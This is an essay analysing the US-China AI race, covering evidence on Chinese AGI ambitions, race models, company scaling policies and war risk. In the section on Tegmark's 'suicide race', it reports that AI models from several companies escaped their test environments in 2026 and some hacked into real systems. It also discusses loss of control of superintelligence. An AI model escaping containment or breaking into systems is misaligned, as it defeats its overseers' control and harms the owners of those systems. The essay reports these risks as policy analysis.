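Aschenbrenner's prediction about chips looks about half right. He argued that 7-nanometre chips would be good enough, and Huawei has since followed the Ascend 910B he discussed with the 910C, which it combines in a large system called the CloudMatrix 384. An article from UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, described the 910C as "comparable to top US offerings". ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, subtitled "Why Huawei Can't Catch Nvidia", is much less optimistic. The analyst Chris McGuire argues there that the key factor is a country's total computing power, which depends on how many chips it can make as well as how good they are. If a Chinese chip does a third as much work as its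 American equivalent, a company needs three times as many. The CloudMatrix 384 doesn't show that China makes enough chips, a question Aschenbrenner left open.

The shortage seems to be real. IT Brief New Zealand reported on a debate in which Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek, who said money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He also complained of needing twice the power to achieve the same results. Gorman thought the United States still had a significant advantage in computing power.

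This counts against Aschenbrenner's view that electricity would be a tighter constraint than chips, at least for China. But as he noted, weaker chips may need more electricity to do the same work, so a country that builds power stations quickly can partly make up for having worse chips. In the United States, the slow permitting he complained about hasn't prevented a boom in AI infrastructure.

Theft is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to leak crucial breakthroughs by about the middle of 2026, and Chinese spies have targeted those laboratories. But a good Chinese model isn't proof of theft, because its developers may have read published papers, trained it on the outputs of American models, or had the idea themselves. A Lawfare critique of the race metaphor calls AI knowledge "leaky" because other developers copy and distil it so quickly. If China gets most of its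 ideas in these ways, better security at American laboratories would slow it less than Aschenbrenner hoped.

China may be better at using AI than at inventing it. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI at scale, including in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. That is a major advantage if, as Ding argues, national power depends on spreading a technology through the economy, but deployment alone does little to bring superintelligence closer.

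### Looking for a Chinese Manhattan Project

People have been claiming for years that China has a national AGI project. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

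In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American project of this kind. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The report did describe China's wish for an AI industry that could withstand American restrictions, but one would expect that of any country in its position.

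Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a model. It defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as humans and as AI that surpasses the best human minds at every task, a much higher standard. These mistakes suggest that the commission took too little care with a very large recommendation, but they are not evidence about what China is doing.

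Lovely looked for evidence of China's aims in the AI development plan its State Council published in 2017. American officials often quote the plan's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The plan also set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of China's AI industry in 2030, only slightly above a commercial forecast Lovely found for the Chinese market. A government that expected AGI to transform its economy would presumably have set a higher target.

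A plan from 2017 can't show what Chinese leaders decided after ChatGPT came out, and Lovely did not claim to have proved that China wasn't racing. The commission may also have seen secret evidence that it couldn't publish. But it published no good evidence, even though it had a strong reason to publish any it could.

### What Chinese leaders, companies and scientists want

The most important recent document is the 2025 "AI Plus" initiative, which Transformer calls China's most comprehensive blueprint for its AI strategy. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to bring AI into as many industries as possible, as the 2015 "Internet Plus" plan aimed to do with the internet. Its most urgent priorities are economic growth and addressing the country's demographic problems.

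AGI does appear in China's main planning document, the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026. Under the plan, China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a cautious phrase that doesn't commit it to any particular approach. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the planners may have meant something less dramatic than Aschenbrenner did.

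The government's handling of computing power is better evidence than the wording of its plans. It has tried to increase the supply for companies of all sizes. Transformer found no concerted move to centralise computing power, which it considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also point to a law of April 2025 that promised private companies stronger protection, a sign that the state might be loosening its control of business.

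Chinese officials have also said a lot about risk. A 2024 resolution that Xi Jinping helped draft proposed an "AI security oversight system". In February 2025, Chinese experts with government support launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and that summer Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan on AI governance. These steps are encouraging, but they don't rule out a race, because a government that wanted superintelligence would also want to be able to control it.

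Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer contrasts this ambition with their budgets. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But if the head of DeepSeek is right that the problem is chips, not money, Chinese companies may be spending little because they can't buy enough chips, so their low spending wouldn't show that they don't want AGI.

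Chinese scientists disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think AGI will need to interact with the physical world, for example through a robot. Their view, rather than a lack of interest in AGI, helps to explain why China hasn't put all its resources into enormous data centres. Zhu's institute exists to develop AGI.

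An unnamed Chinese expert quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* said that there is some interest in AGI, but that it isn't driving Party policy or most private investment. Chinese companies need products that bring in revenue.

There is even less evidence that Chinese leaders expect AI to bring dominance. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Graham Webster of Stanford sees little in China of the "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI common in America.

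A government can believe all this and still compete hard. Altman also compared AI to electricity and the internet in the article where he argued that America had to lead. At a study session in 2018, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Xi ordered China to "occup[y] the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". He clearly wanted China to be a leader in AI, but countries also want to lead in batteries and aircraft, and they don't usually expect the winner to be able to disarm everyone else.

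### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned about race talk in 2018. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and argued that the idea of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win. Almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the story is in the West, and the Chinese describe AI competition differently. In his view, the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

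He then points out that many of the story's leading promoters have investments in AI or want permissive regulation, and that some cite the threat of Chinese dominance to argue for policies that would help them directly. He acknowledges that others believe what they say.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous partly because race talk encourages developers to cut corners, as he and Cave had warned, and partly because believing it could make it true. He adds that supporters of the race disagree about its purpose. Some expect superintelligence and a lasting advantage over every other nation. Others will consider this a fantasy until much later, but will support many of the same measures because AI is important even as an ordinary technology and relations with China are tense. He thinks this confusion would weaken both treaties and deterrence, and asks whether mutually assured destruction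 would have worked if leaders had disagreed widely about what a nuclear weapon could do.

The argument about interests is a good reason to check the story, but it can't show that the story is false, because a company can profit from a claim that is true. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case therefore depends mostly on the evidence about China. He and Loke wrote that most of the government's influential policy advisers were not convinced that AGI was imminent. These advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. It was also unclear whether China's top leaders thought AGI, as Americans usually define it, was desirable.

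That was in 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that the advisers may have changed their minds. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still saw no obvious public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Their review is not fully independent of Transformer's article, because it relies partly on the work of Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper behind much of that article.

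A more serious difficulty is that China's lack of a national AGI project doesn't clearly distinguish it from the United States, which hasn't merged its AI laboratories into one either. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". American companies have come this far without a government plan to build superintelligence. Chinese companies might do the same, and their government would then have to decide what to do with what they had built.

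Some arguments for keeping America ahead don't assume that China is racing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and to change the balance of power between countries. On this view, it would be dangerous for the Chinese Communist Party to have the best AI, whether or not it had raced to build it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing its Chinese competitors, but the argument still applies even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about Chinese intentions. However, it gives much less reason to think that every month counts than to keep a lead.

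### Could China be hiding a project, or start one later?

Governments sometimes hide large weapons programmes, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons, so reassuring public documents can't rule out a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether its computers are training a superintelligent system or running a shopping app.

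There are some signs of secrecy in China. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because it feared that Americans might press them for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. They also mention that the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics. These facts are at least as consistent with a trade dispute and an industrial policy as with a race for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that neither China nor the United States has yet imposed as much secrecy as the nuclear arms race involved.

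China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages the armed forces and civilian companies to share technology, makes the evidence harder to interpret. The army could benefit from a commercial breakthrough without having a separate AGI programme for anyone to discover. But the policy applies to many technologies, so it doesn't show that the army is seeking superintelligence in particular.

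The leading Chinese companies also give away the weights of many of their models. This would be a strange thing to do with a decisive weapon, but it makes sense for a company that is behind and wants customers. If one of them got ahead, it might stop releasing its weights.

China's intentions could change quickly. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Party would take notice once AI was automating software engineers and companies were building trillion-dollar computing clusters. A Chinese leader who thinks of AI as something like electricity might also reconsider after a frightening demonstration, such as one showing what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to a power grid. Mythos can find weaknesses in software that the best human experts had missed. JPMorganChase thinks such models could widen the gap between countries overnight, and it expects China to develop comparable technology.

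Rendall and colleagues worry more that China may feel compelled to race if the American story about a race takes hold. That response would be hard to distinguish from the change Aschenbrenner predicted, because Chinese leaders would see the new AI systems and hear the American speeches at the same time, so each side of the argument could claim to have been right.

### What would a race look like?

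Misjudging a rival can do great harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress for the lack of caution in developing the bomb. Lovely points out that the "missile gap" was imaginary, since the Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the American government dismissed a real Chinese project, it might have very little time to respond.

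It would help to decide in advance which observations should change people's minds.

| What to look at | Race for superintelligence | Ordinary industrial competition | China so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state gathers chips for a few huge training runs | Many companies get chips, largely to run applications | Support for large and small companies, with no concerted move to centralise |
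| Best models | Laboratories keep them secret, even if they lose customers | Companies release or sell them | Companies release many of them openly |
| Money | The state funds research with no prospect of a product | Investment follows revenue | Mostly commercial, with a stress on adoption |
| Researchers | They work at secure sites and stop publishing | They publish and change jobs | Travel warnings, but nothing like nuclear secrecy |
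| Official goals | Leaders set a date for AGI and put someone in charge | Plans set targets for industry and adoption | One cautious line about AGI in the Five-Year Plan |

Computing power is probably the most useful of these signs, because a country short of chips can't train an enormous model without diverting them from other uses. If one Chinese company suddenly received a large share of the country's best chips, that would be much stronger evidence than another speech about AGI. Closed models would be weaker evidence, since American companies keep theirs closed for commercial reasons.

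None of these observations would directly show that Chinese leaders expected the winner to dominate the world. The best evidence of that might be how they reacted to American progress. If they believed that an American superintelligence could disarm them, they would have an urgent reason to protect their nuclear forces, sabotage American data centres or demand strict limits on both countries. A sudden Chinese offer of a treaty could therefore mean that Chinese leaders had come to share Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence can do.

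## Does a national lead buy time for safety?

A country may need a comfortable lead to have time to be careful with superintelligence. Suppose the United States is 24 months ahead of China when its researchers find that they can't trust their newest AI system. They could pause for six months to work on alignment and still be 18 months ahead. If the United States were only two months ahead, the same pause would leave it four months behind. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner therefore calls for a lead of about two years, so that America could "cash in" part of it for safety.

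The idea that a national lead buys time for safety is the best safety argument for racing, because it should appeal even to people whose main fear is loss of control. Leaders who believe that coming second would be a disaster will be reluctant to pause with a rival close behind, even if AI couldn't disarm a nuclear power. A late pause might also achieve more than the same pause today, since researchers could study the dangerous systems directly, with help from very capable AI.

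But racing makes AI safer only if it lengthens the lead on balance and the leader then gives some of that lead up.

### What if the rival speeds up too?

The decision to race could shrink the lead. In a hypothetical case, America would build superintelligence in 60 months without a race, and China would in 84. An American crash programme shortens America's time to 48 months, but it alarms the Chinese government, which starts its own programme and finishes in 53. The lead falls from 24 months to five, so a six-month American pause would let China finish first.

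These numbers are invented, but China may well have more room to speed up than the United States does, since its government hasn't yet concentrated the country's computing power in a few projects. Much depends on whether American restraint would make China less likely to race, as *Against racing to AGI* argues. If China would go at full speed regardless, American restraint would only shorten the lead. In a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do so, starting a race could prevent the better outcome, in which both hold back.

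Even a race that lengthens the lead can leave less time for safety. Suppose China responds weakly in the example and takes 78 months. The United States is then 30 months ahead, and after a six-month pause it has superintelligence in month 54. Without the race, it could have taken the same pause and finished in month 66, so racing leaves it a year less for alignment research. It would have to pause for 18 months instead of six to make up the difference. Aschenbrenner could reply that late months of research are worth much more than early ones, which is plausible, but he would need to show how much more.

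Rendall and colleagues expect a race to draw money and researchers away from safety and make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on essential safety research. Secrecy would also make it harder to debate the risks publicly. They worry that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game like this can't predict what the Chinese government would do, but it does suggest a risk that Aschenbrenner's arithmetic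 leaves out. A bigger American lead might make China less careful, and a Chinese system that escaped control would endanger Americans too.

The United States could lengthen its lead without going faster by protecting its laboratories from theft or restricting China's access to chips. China might respond to those measures too, but they wouldn't make advanced AI arrive sooner in the United States. They may also be necessary, because the best Chinese models are only months behind the strongest American ones, and a six-month pause could use up most or all of that lead.

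### A model of the race to the precipice

The philosophers' version of this problem is older than the rivalry with China. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Their model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*.
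- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If it is small, a mediocre team can easily win by cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety.
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

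If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the weaker team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is *s*, winning is therefore worth at most about *s* − Δ to the weaker team, because that is its chance of success. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by how much the weaker team values that result. Overtaking isn't worth the risk if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose that level of safety, or total safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more, and still win.

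With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 cuts that chance to 40%, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a larger lead lets the leader take more care. But halving the enmity to 0.5, with the lead still at 0.3, also cuts the chance to 40%. If a national race doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no safer than before.

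When neither of the two teams knows any capabilities, including its own, neither can tell whether it needs to cut safety to win. A small cut raises a team's chance of winning by an amount that depends on *µ*, but it also adds risk in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of *µ*/2*e*. If that comes to 1 or more, both teams choose total safety.

When *µ* is 2, the range of possible capabilities is twice the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The paper's formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

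| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, less hostility between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

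The surprising result is that it is always safest for teams to know nobody's capability, including their own, because teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong reason to take risks. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, so the result isn't a general case for hiding progress.

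The percentages depend on the model's simplifying assumptions and aren't forecasts. In the model, each team's capability is random, so no team can gain a lead by racing or provoke a rival into catching up. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed. That last assumption may be too optimistic about AI that nobody yet knows how to control.

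### What happened when people played the game

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about a race to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to 12 players, but a few at conferences had as many as 60.

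The players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn represents about two years, and a team chooses up to two policy actions per turn, such as signing a treaty or blockading Taiwan. It also decides which AI research to fund, and it can keep its choices secret. The teams commit to their choices before they know what the others are doing, and then the facilitator works out the results. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps decide whether the AI is safe, and the odds are better if the team has done more safety research.

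In the games, no team ever delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Companies talked to governments about the importance of safety, then often neglected it until the end. Several teams frequently reached the final technology on the same turn, so none had a lead to use for safety. Theft could also wipe out a lead, and in quite a few games the trailing side attacked to stop the leader. A country that pauses therefore has to worry about sabotage as well as falling behind.

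Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that good outcomes in the games almost always required coordination between competitors, and that pausing before anyone reached AGI often helped. But teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, and when they did, at least one usually cheated. Players representing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, so the facilitators worried less about a Chinese victory, as long as a treaty protected the independence of Western countries.

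The games are limited evidence of how a real race would go. The facilitators had designed the game, and they wrote the paper from their own recollections, with record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans, not Chinese officials. Players may also take more risks than real decision-makers would, because they want to see how the story ends and nobody dies if the AI turns out to be unsafe.

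But many of the players worked on AI or were training to do so, and people who already knew about the dangers might have seemed the most likely to pause. The games are decent evidence that understanding the risk isn't enough to make a leader pause, but weak evidence about how often real governments would pause.

### Is it a suicide race?

Max Tegmark argued in October 2024 that a lead is worthless if nobody can control the AGI it produces. In an ordinary arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes. His premise is that people are closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it.

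If that is right, spending six months of a two-year lead on safety would help only if six months were enough to solve the problem. Tegmark points out that society demands numerical limits on the risk from aircraft and nuclear reactors, and that nobody can provide them for AGI. He would let countries compete over AI tools that developers can show are controllable, and ban the rest.

However, people who fear a dictator using superintelligence to stay in power forever more than they fear losing control of AI may accept some risk of losing control to prevent the dictatorship. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that stopping AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also rejects Tegmark's premise, because he believes that people can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop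 if it came to believe otherwise.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that holding back leaves a 10% chance of losing control of AI and, if people keep control, a 30% chance of a permanent dictatorship. The chance of one or the other is then 37%. If racing halves the risk of dictatorship to 15% but raises the chance of losing control to 30%, the total is about 40%, so racing is slightly worse. If racing raises the chance of losing control to only 20%, the total is 32% and racing is better.

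A dictator can use superintelligence to rule forever only if they can control it. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous a Chinese victory would be if AI were controllable, and still disagree about racing because one of them expects nobody to be in control. Tegmark responds to people who think dictatorship is the more likely danger by arguing that building an AI that nobody can control would still be a mad way to prevent it, for China as well as for America.

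Tegmark's premise is hard to test before it is too late. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several leading companies turned out to have escaped their test environments, and some had hacked into real systems. Developers evidently don't have reliable control over the AI they already sell. This makes his claim much harder to dismiss than an argument about hypothetical machines, though it doesn't prove that developers will still lack control when they build AGI.

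### Whose lead is it?

No single organisation holds the American lead in AI. If the best American company is a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of another American company, it can't pause for six months without falling behind that rival, even though the United States would still be ahead of China.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. A company that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds. The model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering of new models and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three had to follow the same limit on computing power for research,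 the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the example can't show how dangerous the real race is. The benefit of delay also depends on how quickly safety research progresses. But Gan's model seems more realistic than Armstrong and colleagues' in that any company can cause the catastrophe. If one of the three companies slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals also slow part of the way. This reduces the risk, but much less than a common rule would.

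Aschenbrenner's government project would deal with this problem by merging the leading laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend merging teams in most circumstances. Without a merger, the American government would need another way to make all its companies slow down together. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

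### Rules for when a competitor is close

Company safety policies show how firms expect to behave under this pressure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

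Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional version of that commitment. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

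Anthropic uses this reasoning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which it still listed as current on 2 December. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet. Its promises to delay now depend on what its competitors are doing.

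| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
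| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No firm promise to delay, although it would "strongly consider" pausing |

"Highly capable" roughly means that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that it has helped double the pace of AI progress.

The policy's promise for a company with a clear lead is almost exactly Aschenbrenner's argument, applied to a company instead of a country. Anthropic commits to use such a lead for safety, but that may guarantee little. The promise ends when the lead ends, and a company will rarely have clear evidence about what its competitors are about to build. The policy also makes no firm promise for when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

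Anthropic can reasonably argue in its defence that if careful companies always stopped first, careless ones would build the most powerful AI. But each company can make that argument about the others, so all of them may continue at a pace that none would have chosen alone. OpenAI's clause creates a similar risk, because one reckless release could give other developers a reason to weaken their own protections.

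### Has a leading laboratory slowed down?

Anthropic did so in a limited way at the end of November 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models to give its researchers six more weeks to strengthen its safety measures. Its systems for detecting misuse weren't good enough for models this capable. It also restricted its own employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

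This is better evidence than a promise, because Anthropic gave up sales and some of the benefit of using the model itself. In the games, by contrast, nobody paused at the point of deployment. But six weeks is about a quarter of the delay Aschenbrenner had in mind, and holding back a finished model is different from stopping work on the next one. The closest measure to a slowdown in development was an experimental two-week wait before using frontier models to train future ones.

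Amodei thinks examples like this can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that setting an example works better for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

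Amodei now wants legislation that would slow every leading American developer, with tight export controls to keep China behind. That is a more promising way to use a national lead than asking one company to give up its own lead. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Amodei said that Anthropic might extend its own delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, but Johnson reported that he also suggested the company wouldn't hold back alone while competitors passed it.

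## Would a race lead to war, or can it be avoided by agreement?

A country that expects to lose a race to superintelligence might attack the leader before it finishes. This danger follows from Aschenbrenner's premises. If the winner could disarm every other nuclear power, the losers would have only a short time to stop it. In Situational Awareness he writes that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", at least initially, and he sees a real chance that the last stage of the race will happen during a world war.

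Aschenbrenner still wants the United States to race, because he doesn't think an agreement would hold. In *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from the same premises and reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. On those assumptions, they argue, racing defeats its own purpose. Futerman had earlier criticised Aschenbrenner for putting the nation ahead of humanity, but this argument assumes that leaders think only about the nation.

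### Why a rival might attack first

If Chinese leaders learned that an American project would soon produce an AI able to neutralise their nuclear weapons, they could accept permanent subordination or try to stop the project. Katzke and Futerman think the leaders might choose a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hackers, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear weapon. They would hope to destroy the American lead without provoking full nuclear retaliation, and they would have to act before the project finished.

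According to the paper, the United States could race without a significant risk of war only in one of three situations:

1. China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing to build it, and the main American reason for racing disappears.
2. The United States hides its progress. This would be very difficult, because China could watch construction sites, energy use, supply chains and the movements of well-known researchers. The Manhattan Project leaked even in wartime.
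3. China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that it needn't risk an attack. In that case the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

Stopping Chinese spies from stealing the research would protect the American lead but give China more reason to attack. Moving the work to a few well-guarded sites, as Aschenbrenner proposes, would also make the research easier to destroy in a single strike.

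A country might race to build AGI before the Chinese government recognizes its importance, but this plan gets riskier as AI improves, especially if American officials keep telling the world that the winner will take everything. Aschenbrenner expected that recognition to come later. The public evidence also suggests that Chinese leaders don't yet expect AI to let one country dominate the others, which would give them little reason to attack at present.

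Even a fully informed Chinese government might not attack. The American nuclear arsenal would still work, and Katzke and Futerman accept that full retaliation would be about as bad for China as losing the race. Their argument relies on Chinese leaders believing they could keep a war limited. The leaders would also need to know which data centres mattered, and a successful strike might only delay the project. Because they would be risking a disaster now to avoid one they only expected, they would have to be very confident that superintelligence could disarm China. War is therefore most likely if superintelligence would be that powerful, which is also when the race would be worth winning.

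This is a problem for the last step of Aschenbrenner's plan. He would offer China a deal once it was clear the United States would win decisively, which is also when China would have the strongest reason to attack. China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon break it without consequences. An earlier offer would be easier to believe, because each side could still hurt the other.

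Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about loss of control, though they don't estimate how likely it is. They argue that the very fast progress needed for a decisive lead would leave researchers little time to find new ways of controlling AI. An AI that could defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of. They add that even a controllable superintelligence could concentrate power dangerously inside the winning country.

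### Racing as a game

The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is easier to state precisely as a game in which two countries each choose to hold back or race. Higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **The US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

*The Manhattan Trap* describes the race as a trust dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore wants to do what the other does, but both would much prefer that neither race. These figures read the column player's payoff as the first in each pair, because the paper's printed table otherwise contradicts its text.

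The United States could think it quite likely that China would cheat and still do better by keeping the agreement. If the chance that China holds back is *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one ninth.

That reassuring result comes mostly from the payoff of 2 for a country that races alone. Katzke and Futerman set it that low because they expect such a country's victory to bring war, loss of control or tyranny. The required level of trust rises quickly as this payoff increases.

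| Payoff for racing alone | Holding back is better if the rival's chance of holding back is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 or more | No level of trust is enough |

Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Aschenbrenner's view of treaties fits this version.

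Which of the two games applies depends on how likely the winner is to survive. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10, winning alone and surviving is worth 20, and winning and then suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A payoff of 2 for winning alone then implies a 10% chance of surviving. At 45% the payoff is 9, and above 50% it exceeds the payoff for restraint, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman write that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. Restraint does remain a stable outcome in that case, but states would need to trust each other much more. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but their conclusion requires at least a rough estimate.

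An example in their paper shows how a sensible government could decide to race. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Racing therefore looks safer. But if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, restraint would be the safer choice, without any change in either side's values.

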